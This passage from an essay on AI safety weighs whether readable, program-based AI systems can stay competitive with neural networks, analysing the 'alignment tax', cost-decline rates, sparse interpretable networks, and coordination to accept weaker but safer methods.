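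Another option is to restrict the network before training, much as some programming languages forbid open-ended loops. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, extracts readable programs from a variant of the transformer called the Discrete Transformer.

None of this work comes close to converting a large language model into a readable program. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but it may contain readable programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found "induction heads" in real language models. These parts look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it, which is essentially the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small network trained to copy strings. People could check a part like this for mistakes, and perhaps replace it with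 code, while leaving factual knowledge, such as that tires are usually black, in the weights.

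## From weaker performance to failure as a safety strategy

Suppose the critic is right that systems built from explicit programs will perform worse than neural networks. Sutton's essay supports only this part of the objection, because it is about performance and doesn't mention safety. To show that the safety strategy fails, the critic still has to show that people won't use the weaker method where it matters.

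AI safety researchers call this problem the "alignment tax". *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI aligned, or roughly, making it do what people want. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the usual reason for concern. If several companies sell equally capable language models and one makes its model safer but worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a competitor. Making a system readable could also drive customers away, but the damage depends on how large the performance disadvantage is and whether it grows.

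### Fixed penalties and growing gaps

A weaker method might need, say, 100 times as much computation as a network to reach any given level of capability. If the price of computation falls at a steady rate, the weaker method reaches each level later than the network, but the delay stays the same. Alternatively, the weaker method might need 100 times as much computation for an easy task and 10,000 times as much for a hard one, so it falls further behind as the systems improve.

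Both patterns occur among neural networks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. To predict text with modest accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. For better accuracy it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. But when they undid several improvements made to transformers since 2017, the loss of efficiency was about the same at every size. All these networks were small, with at most 29 million weights, and better-tuned LSTMs might have performed better.

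LSTMs are a general learning method with no hand-written knowledge of language. The gap between two methods can therefore grow even when both follow Sutton's advice, and program synthesis could fall increasingly far behind even if the classification premise is false. The LSTM results also show why a test at one scale isn't enough. At the smallest scale, a factor of 7.9 might have looked constant and tolerable.

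### How long a fixed penalty lasts

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

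Suppose a readable system costs 100 times as much as a network, and its cost also falls 13-fold a year. It will reach the network's present cost in about 1.8 years (log 100 / log 13). If it costs 1,000 times as much, it will take about 2.7 years. Even with a 1,000-fold increase, Luna's answers would cost only 40 cents each, not much more than o3's did.

This calculation assumes that the readable system gets cheaper as fast as the network does, which is disputed. Cheaper chips help both, but Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell six times faster than the cost of computation, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as better networks. A program search guided by a language model would benefit from many of those improvements. A plain search through a DSL would gain little except from cheaper chips, and at Knoop's rate of a hundredfold per decade, it would need ten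 years to make up a 100-fold penalty.

The readable system's cost might also fall at an intermediate rate. If it fell 5-fold a year while the network's fell 13-fold, a 100-fold penalty would grow to about 1,760-fold in three years, and the delay would grow from 2.9 years to 4.6.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a score, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices adjusted for quality and found that they fell only about 2.1-fold a year. That estimate changes a lot if it leaves out benchmarks flagged for contamination, whose test questions may have been in the training data.

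| Annual fall in the readable system's cost | Delay from a 100-fold penalty | Delay from a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years after AI first reaches a score) | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 1.6-fold (cheaper computation only, at Knoop's rate) | 10 years | 15 years |

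Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more and more tokens. If that continued, waiting wouldn't make up for the penalty at all.

Even 1.8 years is a long time in AI. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a readable system 1.8 years behind the frontier would be weaker than a model people could run at home. A company could avoid the delay by paying the penalty immediately. This is realistic for an answer that costs a fraction of a cent, but much harder for training, where a 1,000-fold penalty would turn a $100 million run into a $100 billion one.

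### What readability has cost so far

Nobody has measured this penalty for a system built from explicit programs that does everything a language model does. The closest evidence comes from networks that researchers designed to be easier to interpret.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. People could then trace how a network did simple tasks in Python code. One network, for example, used a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections to choose the right closing quotation mark for a piece of text. On average, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

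But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better engineering to remove some of this waste, but think such networks are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which suggests the penalty may grow with size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

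The company Guide Labs reports a much smaller overhead for its language model with 8 billion weights, which has to pass every prediction through a layer of concepts that people can interpret. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes this overhead as small and constant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures how performance improves with training computation and whether the concept layer changes the trend, which is the right kind of test for such a claim.

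If Guide Labs is right, a more limited kind of readability requires a fixed, tolerable loss of performance. People can see which concepts a prediction used, but a network still decides when each concept applies. Gao and colleagues wanted to understand every step, which is closer to what explicit programs offer, and their approach sacrificed far more performance.

### Four generations of models

One commenter on Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* also expected readability to make AI less useful. Ruthenis hopes to build a readable world-model powerful enough to "get us out of the current mess". The commenter objected that people don't understand much of their own thinking, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. A world-model that we understood as well as our own minds might teach us a lot, but the commenter thought it would be nowhere close to competing with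 ordinary AI. The commenter's wild guess was that it would lag by about four model generations, so a readable GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

If each generation took ten times as much computation as the last, a four-generation penalty would be a 10,000-fold difference in computation. At 13-fold growth a year, that is a delay of 3.6 years. If each generation took 100 times as much, the delay would be 7.2 years. The guess is also unclear about whether the penalty would stay at four generations, so that a readable GPT-20 matched GPT-16, or grow, so that it matched only GPT-12.

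Another commenter argued that scaling was a better investment than readability. Ruthenis took this to mean that readability requires more computation as the world-model grows, and replied that the extra computation should stay roughly constant. He thought language models already learn approximately the right structure, and that translating it into a programming language needs about the same additional computation whatever the size. The commenter was willing to accept this, but said the real problem was labour, because readable AI needs many hours of skilled research, while companies can improve unreadable AI by buying more computing power. The commenter concluded that better unreadable models were worth far more than readable ones, at least until AI could do the research itself.

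Ruthenis had also expected an objection about labour. He wanted general methods that improve with computation and data to do everything except the final reading. He thought reading the modules that mattered would take a tiny effort compared with making language models another ten times larger. The commenter doubted that people could develop these general methods without first automating AI research.

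Ruthenis's flat cost leaves out the time needed to find a readable translation, but the commenter's comparison leaves out something more important. It explicitly excludes existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, which is the main reason to want readable AI. The comparison is therefore poor advice about what people should build, though it could still be a good prediction of what companies will build if they also ignore the risk.

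### Agreeing to use the weaker method

According to *Alignment tax*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it, for example by helping them coordinate. A participant in another online discussion proposed a blunt version of the second approach, arguing that if neural networks will probably kill everyone and logic-based systems probably won't, people should tell everyone so and agree to use the method that works worse.

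This challenges the competition premise directly, because customers can't switch to a stronger system if nobody offers one. But the agreement would have to include everyone able to build a dangerous network, and they would need a way to detect cheating. They would also have to believe that networks are that dangerous and that programs are safer, which depends partly on whether they stay readable.

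The weaker method must also work well enough to be worth using. The proposal was a reply to someone who thought rule-based systems were unlikely to work even with decades of effort, and who therefore favoured a permanent worldwide halt. If that prediction is right, an agreement to use only rule-based systems would amount to a halt anyway.

A growing gap would make the agreement harder to keep. If the penalty stayed at 100-fold and costs fell 13-fold a year for both methods, a developer who cheated would gain a lead of about 1.8 years, regardless of when they cheated. If the gap grew, the lead to be gained by cheating would increase every year.

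How long people would have to accept weaker performance also matters. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes problems that people can solve once from those, such as computer security, that change as the technology advances. A correct proof checker is close to a permanent solution, because it can also check proofs about much more capable systems. A specification of harm would probably need revising, since new abilities create new ways to cause harm.

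### Where a weaker method may be enough

The competition premise is weaker for tasks where a mistake is very costly. Suppose a network makes a decision for $1 and a readable system makes it for $100, while a serious mistake costs $50 million. The readable system is worth the extra $99 if it makes at least two fewer serious mistakes per million decisions. But if other people bear most of the damage, the network is still cheaper for the company using it.

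*can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe systems only for the less than 1% of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. It argues that the overall cost would then be small, but that depends on how much more the safe systems cost. If 1% of tasks cost 100 times as much, the total cost roughly doubles. If they cost 1,000 times as much, the total is about eleven times as high. To keep the increase to 10% when safe systems cost 100 times as much, only about 0.1% of tasks could use them. Somebody also has to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, and if a neural network does this, its mistakes could let some through.

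The premise is also weak where an explicit program already performs well enough. A company gains nothing from a more capable compiler if the current one translates every program correctly and quickly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* observes that a lot of useful work needs only a good enough model, not the smartest one. But its examples include reading every scientific paper on a topic, which language models do much better than explicit programs. So demand for cheap, adequate AI isn't necessarily demand for readable AI.

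How good a program needs to be can also depend on other people's systems. A readable program might balance supply and demand on a power grid for decades, however capable neural networks become. But a readable program that defends the same grid against an attacker using a neural network would have to keep improving as those networks did.
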